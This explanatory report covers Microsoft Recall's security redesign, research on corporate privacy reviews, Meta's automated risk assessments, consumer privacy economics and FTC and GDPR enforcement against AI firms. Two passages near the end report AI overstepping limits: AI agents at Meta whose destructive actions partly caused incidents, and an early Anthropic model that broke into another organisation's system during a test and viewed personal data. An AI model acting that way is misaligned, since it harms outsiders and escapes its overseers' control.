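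Secrecy was one reason for the late discovery. According to Directions on Microsoft (2024), a firm of analysts, Recall had received little or no outside testing because Microsoft wanted to surprise people on launch day. Internal checks before the launch evidently did not prevent the use of a plain-text database. Only weeks earlier, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had written to all staff that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "do security". Beaumont quoted the memo and wrote that Recall would show whether Nadella meant it.

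Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) describes the new design. Recall takes no screenshots unless the user turns it on, and users can remove it from Windows. A filter, on by default, stops Recall from saving screenshots in which it detects passwords, national ID numbers or credit card numbers. Recall encrypts each saved screenshot with a separate key.

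The keys are protected in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of Windows cannot read, even with administrator rights. To search, the user signs in with Windows Hello, Microsoft's face and fingerprint recognition. Software in the enclave then decrypts what the search needs and passes only the results to the Recall window. The permission expires after a while, and a limit on attempts slows any program that tries to extract everything through repeated searches.

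Microsoft's security team spent months attacking the new version, and the company hired an outside firm to do the same. Microsoft did not name the firm or publish the firm's findings in the post. Meta and Google later let outsiders read reports on their protected systems, including the flaws auditors found.

Microsoft tested the redesigned Recall with Windows Insiders, then released it to all owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, eleven months after first announcing the feature. Microsoft gave organisations stronger protection than individuals. Its guide for administrators, *Manage Recall*, states that Windows disables and removes Recall on computers that an organisation manages. An administrator can make Recall available but cannot turn on screenshots on an employee's behalf.

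### Filters and apps that block Recall

The filter has to recognise sensitive material in whatever form it appears on screen. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports that Recall had captured credit card and social security numbers before the 2025 release. Microsoft claims only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of such data. Even if the filter catches 99% of screens showing a password or card number, Recall would still save about ten a year for someone who sees 20 a week.

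Users can also exclude particular websites, but Microsoft's guide lists several gaps. Recall excludes a site only while it is in the current tab or the foreground, so screenshots may still show parts of the page embedded in another site, or the site's name in the browser history. Website exclusion works in Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome. In other browsers based on Chrome's code, Recall can leave out private browsing but not a chosen site, such as a bank's.

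Recall can save messages from people who don't use it and can't control the recipient's settings. If someone sends a friend a message that disappears after an hour, and the friend has turned Recall on, a screenshot of the message may remain on the friend's computer for months. Unless the friend sets a time limit, Recall deletes old screenshots only when it runs out of its allotted space, which is 25 gigabytes on the eligible PCs with the least storage.

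In May 2025, the messaging app Signal blocked Recall from capturing its window, as Schneier on Security's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025) noted. Signal marks the window as copyright-protected, as a film service might, and Recall does not save protected content. This workaround is effective, but it relies on Microsoft continuing to respect the mark.

### Recall in 2026

Hagenah returned in 2026 with a tool for the redesigned version. A malicious program waits on the computer until the owner opens Recall and signs in, then copies what the enclave has decrypted for display, without breaking the encryption. "The vault door is titanium", Hagenah wrote, but the wall next to it is "drywall" (quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*).

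Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability, because Recall was working as documented. The documentation does describe the Recall window as outside the protected area. But Microsoft had written in 2024 that expiring permissions would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is what Hagenah's tool does. According to Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions*, the tool's access can last long after the owner has stopped using Recall.

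The redesign still made theft harder. In 2024 a thief could copy the database from any PC running Recall, while the new tool generally needs the owner to sign in to Recall first. A program running under the owner's account can also read many other private files, which is a fair point in Microsoft's defense, but few of those files record months of what the owner has looked at.

Recall has not become popular enough to justify the effort. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) reported in April that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it. Windows Central's *You won* had reported in January that, according to unnamed sources, Microsoft regarded Recall in its current form as a failure and was looking for ways to develop the idea, perhaps under another name.

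Context Vault, a possible successor to Recall, appeared in October in an unlisted entry in Microsoft's app store. Users choose which pages, files and screenshots to save and can then ask an AI model about them, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. The app saves nothing automatically, so it holds much less than Recall does. But Huculak (2026) points out in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that the test version can use models in the cloud and that other companies' AI tools might be able to read what the user has saved. Microsoft has not announced the app or connected it with Recall.

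Competitors still find the idea behind Recall attractive. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT on the Mac a feature called Computer History that remembers what people do on their computers. Windows Central immediately compared it to Recall in *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity*.

### Why the outcomes may have differed

Amazon withdrew the Alexa setting within two weeks of telling its customers, while Microsoft delayed Recall, a flagship feature, by almost a year. The cases differ in at least four ways that could explain the contrast, and two cases are too few to establish which of them, if any, did.

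| | Alexa setting | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Under 0.03% of customers | No customers yet, but potentially every buyer of a Copilot+ PC |
| Could outsiders demonstrate the harm? | Hardly, because Amazon handles and deletes the audio on its own servers | Yes, in seconds and on their own PCs |
| Business customers | Few, since people mostly use Alexa at home | Very important to Windows |
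| Need for the data | Alexa+ has to send requests to Amazon's servers | Microsoft does not receive the screenshots |

The number of people affected does not explain the two companies' decisions as clearly as it seems to. Nobody had bought a PC with Recall when Microsoft changed its plans, so the company was responding to people who feared what Recall might do to them. Amazon withdrew a setting that people were using, but there were too few of them to generate much protest.

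The demonstrations probably mattered more. Beaumont built a website where he could upload a Recall database and search it instantly, which was far more persuasive than a warning that a database might be unsafe. Amazon's critics could say only that recordings on a server might leak or that the company might not delete them. In the children's case, it took government action to reveal such a failure.

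The evidence about business customers is thinner. Microsoft said it had heard "a clear signal" before the release but did not say from whom. CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs* quotes a critic who warned that Recall would make a chief executive's laptop a more attractive target, an argument likely to concern corporate IT departments. Microsoft removed Recall from managed computers by default, which suggests that it took such customers seriously. Even so, in April 2025 the University of Pennsylvania's security office strongly urged its administrators to disable the redesigned version, according to GeekWire.

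Microsoft could protect the screenshots without giving up any data, because it had never planned to collect them. It lost time and a selling point for its new PCs. Amazon needed at least the words of each request for Alexa+, and keeping the old setting would have meant maintaining a second way of handling speech. Amazon could still have kept the setting for people content with the old Alexa, since the three Echo models that offered it already had the software.

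## Who decides inside a company, and who can stop a launch

Microsoft withdrew Recall five days before its planned release because outsiders had shown how easily a thief could copy its data. A privacy review, a company's internal check of a product's data use before launch, is supposed to find such problems earlier. How well it works depends on when the reviewers see the product and whether they can stop the launch.

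### From proposal to launch

Procedures differ between companies, but a hypothetical team that wants to train a voice assistant on customers' recordings would typically go through these steps:

1. The team describes which recordings it wants, what for, how long it will keep them and when it hopes to launch.
2. Privacy lawyers compare the plan with the law and with the company's privacy commitments. Privacy engineers check what the software will do with the recordings and who can get at them.
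3. The reviewers approve the plan or ask for changes, such as opt-in or a shorter retention period.
4. If the team objects, for instance because opt-in would bring in too few recordings, the dispute goes to more senior managers and sometimes to the chief executive.

The people involved have different powers.

| Power | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Warn of a risk, which others may then accept | John Giannandrea, who reportedly raised privacy concerns at Apple about using ChatGPT |
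| Delay | Withhold an approval that the team needs before launch | Meta's risk reviewers, until 2025 |
| Refuse | Stop the plan, unless someone more senior overrules the decision | Craig Federighi, who reportedly vetoed the use of Google's cloud at Apple |

Reviewers who can delay a launch have bargaining power, because a team with a deadline will often accept a change to get their approval. But a senior executive can usually overrule them, and that executive may also be responsible for the product's success.

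### What privacy officers and engineers told researchers

*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2011) was the first study in fifteen years of how American companies manage privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the profession regarded as leaders. Their book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), covered the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They told the blog TeachPrivacy that they also spoke to engineers at the same firms and to regulators.

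The American officers treated the law as a minimum and saw their job as keeping customers' trust, which meant keeping up with people's changing expectations. They said companies had come to take privacy seriously because the FTC had begun to act on it, states had passed laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and campaigners and journalists were paying attention. Some had their jobs because of FTC cases against their employers. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies tended to set up compliance procedures instead of making privacy part of everyday work.

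The officers recommended a powerful privacy chief with access to the board, together with trained staff inside each business unit. Most said senior executives in those units had the main responsibility for privacy. These executives can order product changes, but they usually also have sales or growth targets to meet.

For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers, as well as 14 lawyers at private firms, over 16 months, and based the article on 40 of these interviews. Nine of the technologists explicitly equated privacy with encryption. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case in a five-minute talk. Several former Google employees said that the company's privacy team cared mostly about security. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

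Waldman did not claim that his sample was representative. He recruited about a third of his interviewees through earlier ones, which tends to select similar people. He found that companies that had faced strong action from regulators were better at building privacy into their products, which fits what the privacy officers had said about the FTC.

Waldman argues in *Industry Unbound* (2021) that even employees who consider themselves privacy advocates end up helping their companies collect data. He spent nearly four years on the research and read confidential company documents. He conducted 125 interviews, according to Paul Ohm's review in the law journal Jotwell, and embedded himself in three unnamed companies, according to ZDNET.

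According to Waldman, companies gain this help partly by defining privacy as giving users control. When he asked an acquaintance at Facebook whether Mark Zuckerberg really cared about his privacy, the man pointed to the settings that let users control their information. He also mentioned his team's efforts to prevent another scandal like Cambridge Analytica, in which a data analytics company obtained the data of 87 million Facebook users without their knowledge. Waldman asked whether Facebook's lawyers hadn't argued to the FTC that these users had consented. The man paused, then replied, "we don't always live up to our standards, but who does?"

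Ohm describes two "traps" from the book that limit what such employees can do. In the access trap, they believe they must choose which objections to raise, because someone who objects to everything will stop being invited to meetings. The expertise trap confines them to a narrow speciality. For instance, a lawyer assigned to check the wording of a consent screen may never get to ask whether the company needs the data.

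The researchers disagree partly because they asked different people. A privacy officer who persuades the board to adopt a strict policy can truthfully report success, while an engineer three levels down may never hear of the policy. Bamberger and Mulligan also chose officers with strong reputations, so their findings may reflect the best programmes more than typical ones.

Researchers disagree about what privacy staff achieve. Bamberger and Mulligan think these employees fill gaps in the law, while Waldman thinks they mostly make data collection look respectable. His view is plausible for companies that depend on advertising, but his method makes it hard to prove. If a reviewer stops a bad idea in its first week, the engineers Waldman interviewed may not have heard of it. A count of the proposals that reviewers changed or stopped would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish one.

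### Privacy work on AI products

More recent studies of people who build AI products give Waldman's account some support. For *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners at 25 companies, each about a specific consumer AI product. All of them had done some privacy work on their product, so they probably knew and cared more about privacy than most of their colleagues. But they mainly followed regulations and company policy, and had little motivation to go beyond the minimum. They defined privacy as protecting users from harm but hardly ever involved users in the work.

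Lee and colleagues also found that legal requirements let practitioners prioritize privacy even when the company cared more about other goals, such as the model's performance. An engineer may win an argument by citing the law when citing users' preferences would have failed. But this only works for protections the law requires. The practitioners' tools were also rarely designed for AI. An ordinary checklist might cover where the company stores a customer's messages, but not whether a model trained on them could repeat them to a stranger.

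Designers may have even less contact with privacy review. *PrivacyMotiv* (2025) reports interviews with 16 product designers, none of whom had conducted a privacy review. Nearly all regularly took part in design reviews, but these dealt with questions such as whether a feature could ship in the next few weeks and why customers were leaving. Some worked at large organisations with legal or ethics departments, but these departments played little part in those reviews.

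Employees differ in how much they worry about privacy and security. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), a study of product managers at Microsoft, one asked for more "willingness to slow down in the name of privacy and security", even if the company lost an early lead in the market. Another was not very worried, because Microsoft already had solid controls around its AI tools.

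A company may also see a commercial benefit in privacy. *Privacy Engineering* (2026), a review of the research literature, describes the view that privacy work mainly prevents penalties and contrasts it with industry reports that the work also improves a company's reputation. The prospect of a better reputation gives managers a reason to do more than the law requires, but mostly where customers can notice the difference.

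### Meta's automated reviews

Until 2025, people carried out almost all of Meta's reviews of new features, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). They checked for privacy risks, as the FTC requires, and for harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content. Meta could not release a feature to users until the reviewers approved it.

NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met these requirements, so human reviewers can no longer delay most launches. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk or those for which the team wants more advice, but the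 team decides which projects get this review.

A former Meta executive told NPR that if the change meant "more stuff launching faster, with less rigorous scrutiny", it would increase risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible".

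Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle new and complex issues. It said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Meta's Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions about products and data in the European Union.

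There is a reasonable argument for the plan. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on Facebook's policy team, told NPR that automated systems could reduce duplicated work, though people would still need to check them. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers handle 1,000 projects a year, 50 of which have a serious privacy problem. If software takes over 900, reviewers can spend ten times as long on each of the other 100. Users would be better off if those 100 included all 50 problem projects, but if they included only 40, ten would launch without human review. The result depends on the questionnaire, and the people who fill it in want to launch and may not recognise the risk.

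In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, says the number was unspecified, while Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts it at more than 100. In a memo quoted in Futurism's *Risky Business*, Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, wrote that technology could now handle "many routine decisions", which would free staff for the most complex ones. Meta therefore used at least some of the time it saved to employ fewer people.

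Meta announced that same month that it would use AI chats for advertising. By its own account, people should have reviewed such a new use of data, but the review is not public.

There is little evidence so far on whether automated reviews have let more problems through. In August 2026 Reuters reported on Meta's wider attempt to hand work to AI. According to a Ukrainian summary of the report, InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%. Over a year, changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220%, and new or updated features reaching users rose by 36%. If all three figures cover the same period, incidents per code change fell by more than half (1.4 / 3.2 = 0.44), while incidents per feature barely changed (1.4 / 1.36 = 1.03). According to the summary, AI agents that took destructive actions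 partly caused the incidents. It does not mention the risk reviews.

Meta has also continued to build privacy rules into its software. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes controls that apply when a program accesses data, so that a privacy requirement still holds as the data moves between Meta's systems. Such controls can enforce a rule far more consistently than a reviewer who reads a plan once, but someone still has to decide the rule, such as whether advertising systems may use conversations at all.

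### How sincere staff can still produce weak privacy

Employees may care about privacy and still work towards targets that leave it out. According to NPR, Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Companies can easily count launches, users and revenue, but not customers' discomfort at being overheard. A programmer who had worked at start-ups told Waldman that privacy was one of a thousand things to do: "It wasn't essential to our success, so it didn't get done."

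Whistleblowers and regulators have accused companies of putting growth or profit first, but these accusations are not findings. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, alleged that the company did too little about misinformation and teenagers' safety because it was pursuing growth. Ohm notes that her case was not mainly about privacy. The FTC made a similar accusation over Alexa's recordings of children, and Amazon denied the accusation when it settled.

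Privacy can also weaken through a series of small exceptions. Suppose that each exception a team requests, such as keeping a log for another month or giving one more group access, adds a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year. A reviewer may sensibly decide that a useful feature is worth that risk. After 20 such decisions, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%.

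Nobody would have approved an 18% risk in a single request, but it accumulated through smaller ones. This is more likely to happen when reviewers save their influence for important disputes and let small ones go. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI over its advertising, feared that the company's standards would erode in a similar way.

The timing of a privacy review also affects what it can change, because a design takes much more work to change once engineers have built it. Suppose that storing recordings only on customers' phones would add two weeks if the team planned for it from the start, but twelve weeks just before launch. A manager who thinks the added privacy is worth a delay of up to four weeks will agree to the early request and refuse the late one, despite valuing privacy equally in both cases. A reviewer who asks late will probably settle for a quicker change, such as a clearer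 notice or another switch in the settings.

The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed wanted trained staff inside the business units, partly to spot problems early. Google was also supposed to have privacy specialists in its design teams, but former employees told Waldman that the privacy team often acted as a separate department that cleared products at the end of the design process.

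## Whether customers and regulators make privacy commitments hold

A privacy reviewer has a stronger case inside a company if weakening a privacy commitment would drive customers away or attract a regulator's attention. Both risks depend on who the customers are and exactly what the company promised.

### What people will pay for privacy

In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007) tested whether shoppers would pay more to buy from a website with a better privacy policy. They recruited people in Pittsburgh and excluded the one-eighth of applicants who saw little privacy risk in online shopping. Each participant received $45 to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy from real websites with their own credit card, and kept whatever they did not spend. Each product cost about $15. The cheapest site came first in the search results and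 had no privacy rating, while sites with better ratings charged slightly more.

One group saw each site's privacy rating as a row of green boxes beside the price. A second group saw the same boxes but learned that they measured accessibility for people with impaired sight. A third saw no boxes. With 16 people in each group, the average price paid for batteries was $14.64 without boxes, $14.69 with accessibility boxes and $15.23 with privacy boxes. People who saw privacy ratings paid 59 cents (about 4%) more for batteries than those who saw no boxes, and 62 cents more for the sex toy. The accessibility boxes made almost no difference, so people were responding to the privacy information rather than the boxes themselves.

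The study later appeared in a journal. INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011) reports that shoppers who saw privacy ratings made 47.4% of their battery purchases from the most private sites, compared with 5.6% among those who saw no rating boxes.

The 4% is a rough guide at best. All the participants were already worried about privacy, and they were spending money they had just been given. On the other hand, nine people refused to make at least one of the purchases and the researchers replaced them, so some of the most cautious shoppers may be missing from the results. The best-rated sites also cost only slightly more than the cheapest, so the study didn't test whether anyone would pay, say, $5 extra.

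Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, found people much less protective of privacy. They ran a field experiment while thousands of MIT students were getting digital wallets. They asked students for their friends' contact details and offered some of them pizza in return. This small incentive sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. More information about the privacy trade-offs did not bring students' choices closer to those preferences, and Athey and colleagues concluded that "notice and choice" is unlikely to protect people.

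The difference in how the choices were presented helps explain the seemingly conflicting results. The Pittsburgh shoppers saw a simple privacy rating next to the price, and the sites sold the same batteries. The students had to think about an unfamiliar technology, and the easiest option was often not the most private. Choosing a chatbot is more like the students' choice of a wallet. People compare assistants mainly on what they can do, without privacy ratings beside them, and a setting that is on by default influences users much as putting a wallet at the top of the list influenced the students.

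### What chatbot users do

There is little evidence about chatbot users themselves. In the small survey that Tao and colleagues cite, 7% had opted out of training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could show how common this is by publishing counts of their own users who opt out, but they have little reason to do so.

According to an older survey cited by Tsai and colleagues, most Americans who had noticed privacy policies on popular websites wrongly believed that a link to one meant their data was protected. That belief would help a company whose policy permits almost everything as much as one that handles data carefully.

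Few people seem to leave over a change in data use. ChatGPT still has 1.2 billion weekly users ten months after OpenAI began showing ads, and ads are far easier to notice than training on user data. Those who do leave may not gain much privacy. When Anthropic dropped its stricter default in 2025, a customer who objected would apparently have found the looser default at the other five developers in the Stanford comparison.

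### A model of competition on privacy

Economists have asked when competition would reward a company for using less data. *Competing with Privacy* (Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane, 2015) models two firms that offer similar online services. Each can earn money by charging users, by exploiting their information (for instance through targeted advertising), or both. Users see each firm's price and how much of their information it exploits, then choose a firm and decide how much information to give it.

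Leaving aside personal taste for one firm over the other, a version of the model gives a user's benefit as

v × y × (1 − y − d) − p.

Here v is how much the user values the service, y is how much information they provide, d is the share of that information the firm exploits, and p is the price. Providing information improves the service up to a point, and exploitation makes it worse. A sensible user provides y = (1 − d) / 2, so users provide less information when the firm exploits a larger share of it.

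Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of exploited information earns the firm $100. If the firm exploits nothing, the user provides 0.5 units and gets a benefit of 0.25v before paying. If it exploits 40% of the information, the user provides 0.3 units and the benefit falls to 0.09v. The firm then exploits 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 units and earns $12.

For a user with v = $50, the lost benefit is 0.16 × $50 = $8. The firm gains more than that, so it can cut its price by $10 and leave both sides better off. For a user with v = $200, the lost benefit is $32. The firm would do better to leave that user's data alone and charge for the service.

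This leads to several predictions. Two competing firms tend to specialise, one charging for a private service and the other exploiting data and subsidising its users. The firm that exploits data earns more when people are unwilling to pay much. Competing firms usually exploit less information in total than a monopoly would, but fiercer competition can increase the amount again, because firms may cut prices and make up the money from data.

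Chatbots partly fit the model. OpenAI subsidises free users with ads, while Anthropic shows no ads and earns its revenue from subscriptions and business contracts. But OpenAI also shows ads to paying Go subscribers. Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane expect a firm to make money from both prices and user data mainly when it has considerable market power, which describes ChatGPT reasonably well. Training on chats fits the model less well than advertising does, because it can also improve the service for the people whose chats the company uses.

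At December's rate of $3 billion a year, OpenAI's advertising revenue comes to $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, although not all of them see ads. Many people might pay $2.50 a year to keep their chats out of advertising, but OpenAI does not sell that option on its own.

The model also explicitly assumes that consumers are rational and know what each firm does with their information. Without that knowledge, if the firm in the example secretly raised its exploitation from nothing to 40%, its users would still provide 0.5 units, and it would earn $20 from each instead of $12. An honest competitor would gain no customers from its restraint. Most chatbot users are probably more like the Pittsburgh shoppers who saw no ratings, over 80% of whom bought their batteries from the cheapest site.

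### Why organisations get stricter terms

Business customers are much closer to the informed buyers in the model. They employ lawyers to read the terms and security staff to question the supplier, and they can ask for independent audit reports. Many also have legal duties. Under the GDPR, for example, a bank that has a supplier process its customers' personal data must have a contract limiting what the supplier does with it.

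Organisations also buy in bulk. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that they supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year. One such contract brings in as much as about 4,200 people paying $20 a month, and a single purchasing department can cancel it, whereas those subscribers would each have to decide to leave. Anthropic's partial retreat on data retention in 2026 is an example of what this bargaining power can achieve.

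The resulting terms can be firm. Under its contract for American schools, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content". That protection applies automatically when a teacher asks Claude about a pupil's essay through the school's account. If the teacher uses a personal account instead, Anthropic may train on the question unless the teacher has opted out.

Privacy terms depend more on the type of contract than on the amount paid, so paying consumers often get the consumer default. Anthropic and OpenAI both train on subscribers' chats by default, and OpenAI does so even for those who pay enough to avoid ads. A hobbyist who spends a few dollars on Anthropic's API gets commercial terms without negotiating, because the company offers small API customers much the same standard contract that large ones insist on.

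Companies may be especially reluctant to exempt paying consumers' data from training, because subscribers probably use AI for harder work, such as long coding sessions, which is more useful for training. No company has confirmed this reasoning. Subscribers can still opt out, which gives them most of the protection businesses get by default.

### Broken promises under American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission relies heavily on its power to act against deception. Under its long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If a chatbot company promised to delete chats within 30 days but kept them for a year in a backup its engineers had forgotten, their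 honest mistake would not be a complete defence.

Companies can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first, and the FTC has tried to limit how they do so. In February 2024 its staff warned AI companies that they might be acting unfairly or deceptively if they began training AI on customers' data and disclosed this only through a quiet, retroactive change to their privacy policies. The staff cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme. The company had loosened its policy on sharing data and applied the new version to information it had already collected.

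Anthropic and Meta both avoided this problem in 2025 by announcing their changes in advance and excluding most or all earlier conversations. Under the warning, a company can still loosen a privacy commitment if it gives clear notice.

In October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each was 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation seems to be mainly about safety incidents, and the demands are not evidence that either company broke a promise. Still, an investigator who wanted to know whether a company had misled people about their data would need these same kinds of documents,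 because the marketing shows what the company told customers and the internal records show what it did.

Deception law holds a company to its promises but does not require it to promise much. Anthropic's 2024 statement that it would train only with "explicit permission" gave the FTC something precise to enforce. Meta's statement that it keeps information "as long as we need it" gives the agency very little. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less, even if the company intends to treat data well. The groups that complained to the FTC about Meta's use of AI chats for advertising faced this limit, because Meta had announced the practice before it began.

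### The European requirement of a legal basis

In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, regardless of what it has promised. The GDPR lists six, and the two that matter most for AI training are consent and legitimate interest. A company relying on legitimate interest must show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the data and has no less intrusive way to achieve that purpose, and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. People may object to this use of their data. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities said jointly that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest, depending on the facts of each case.

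In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training its AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The organisation was from North Rhine-Westphalia. After a preliminary examination, the court found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative that would intrude less. It also gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make them private.

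The Cologne ruling was a clear win for Meta, but it would be risky to extend it to private conversations. Someone who tells a chatbot about a miscarriage has not accepted an audience of strangers, as someone who posts a holiday photograph publicly has. Health data also has extra protection under the GDPR. A court that weighed a company's interest against the privacy of such chats could well decide differently. The ruling also came in urgent proceedings, where a court examines the law and evidence more briefly than in a full trial.

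In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law. It would give developers more certainty, but would also confirm that they may train on personal data unless people opt out, in a region with some of the world's strictest privacy rules.

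Even so, the European approach gives Meta AI users in the EU a form for objecting to training, while American deception law gives users in the US neither a form nor a switch. Strict rules can also delay products in Europe, as has happened with Siri AI, although that dispute is about competition law.

### Fines and orders

A fine takes money from a company, whereas an order can change what it is allowed to build. The table compares four cases.

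| Case | Payment | What the company had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019 | $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue | Review new products for privacy risks and submit to outside assessments |
| Amazon's Alexa, 2023 | $25 million, about 26 minutes of its 2022 revenue | Delete children's inactive accounts and stop using voice data after a deletion request |
| Everalbum, a photo app, 2021 | None | Delete facial recognition models built from users' photos |
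| OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | None at the time | Explain its data use and let Europeans object to training before ChatGPT returned |

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company later violates it, which is why Facebook's second case cost so much more than its first. Some laws, such as the children's privacy law the government used against Amazon, allow fines for a first violation.

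A fine the size of Amazon's $25 million would be very small relative to a fast-growing AI company's revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17.0 billion, so $25 million would be just over three hours' revenue. The GDPR allows much larger fines, up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue for the most serious violations, which would be about $2.7 billion if Anthropic earned revenue at that quarter's pace for a year.

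The Everalbum order shows why a developer might fear losing a model more than paying a fine. Suppose a company spent $1 billion on a model trained partly on chats it had promised not to use. A 5% chance of having to delete the model would cost it $50 million on average, twice as much as a guaranteed $25 million fine. Deletion would also leave the company without its product while it trained a replacement. Regulators have rarely ordered deletion, and a court might hesitate to order it for a model that millions of people use at work. Italy's action against ChatGPT also interrupted a product, but without destroying the model. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service there and within about four weeks had made enough changes to return.

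Anthropic treats both kinds of consequence as risks to its business. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs to sell shares to the American public. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic used the filing to disclose that the FTC's demand covers privacy and data protection, and to warn that it could face consumer protection claims. Curi adds that Anthropic told investors the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The filing also describes a privacy failure that no setting in Claude could have prevented, in which an early model broke into another organisation's system during a test and viewed one person's personal data.

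The filing describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, presumably including Claude's users. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this duty, so a user whose chats the company mishandled could not sue under it.

Investors have a remedy for privacy failures that users lack. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. Facebook had told investors that user data might be misused when it already knew this had happened in the Cambridge Analytica case. A listed AI company that hid a serious privacy failure could face similar charges, even if its promises to users were too vague to break.
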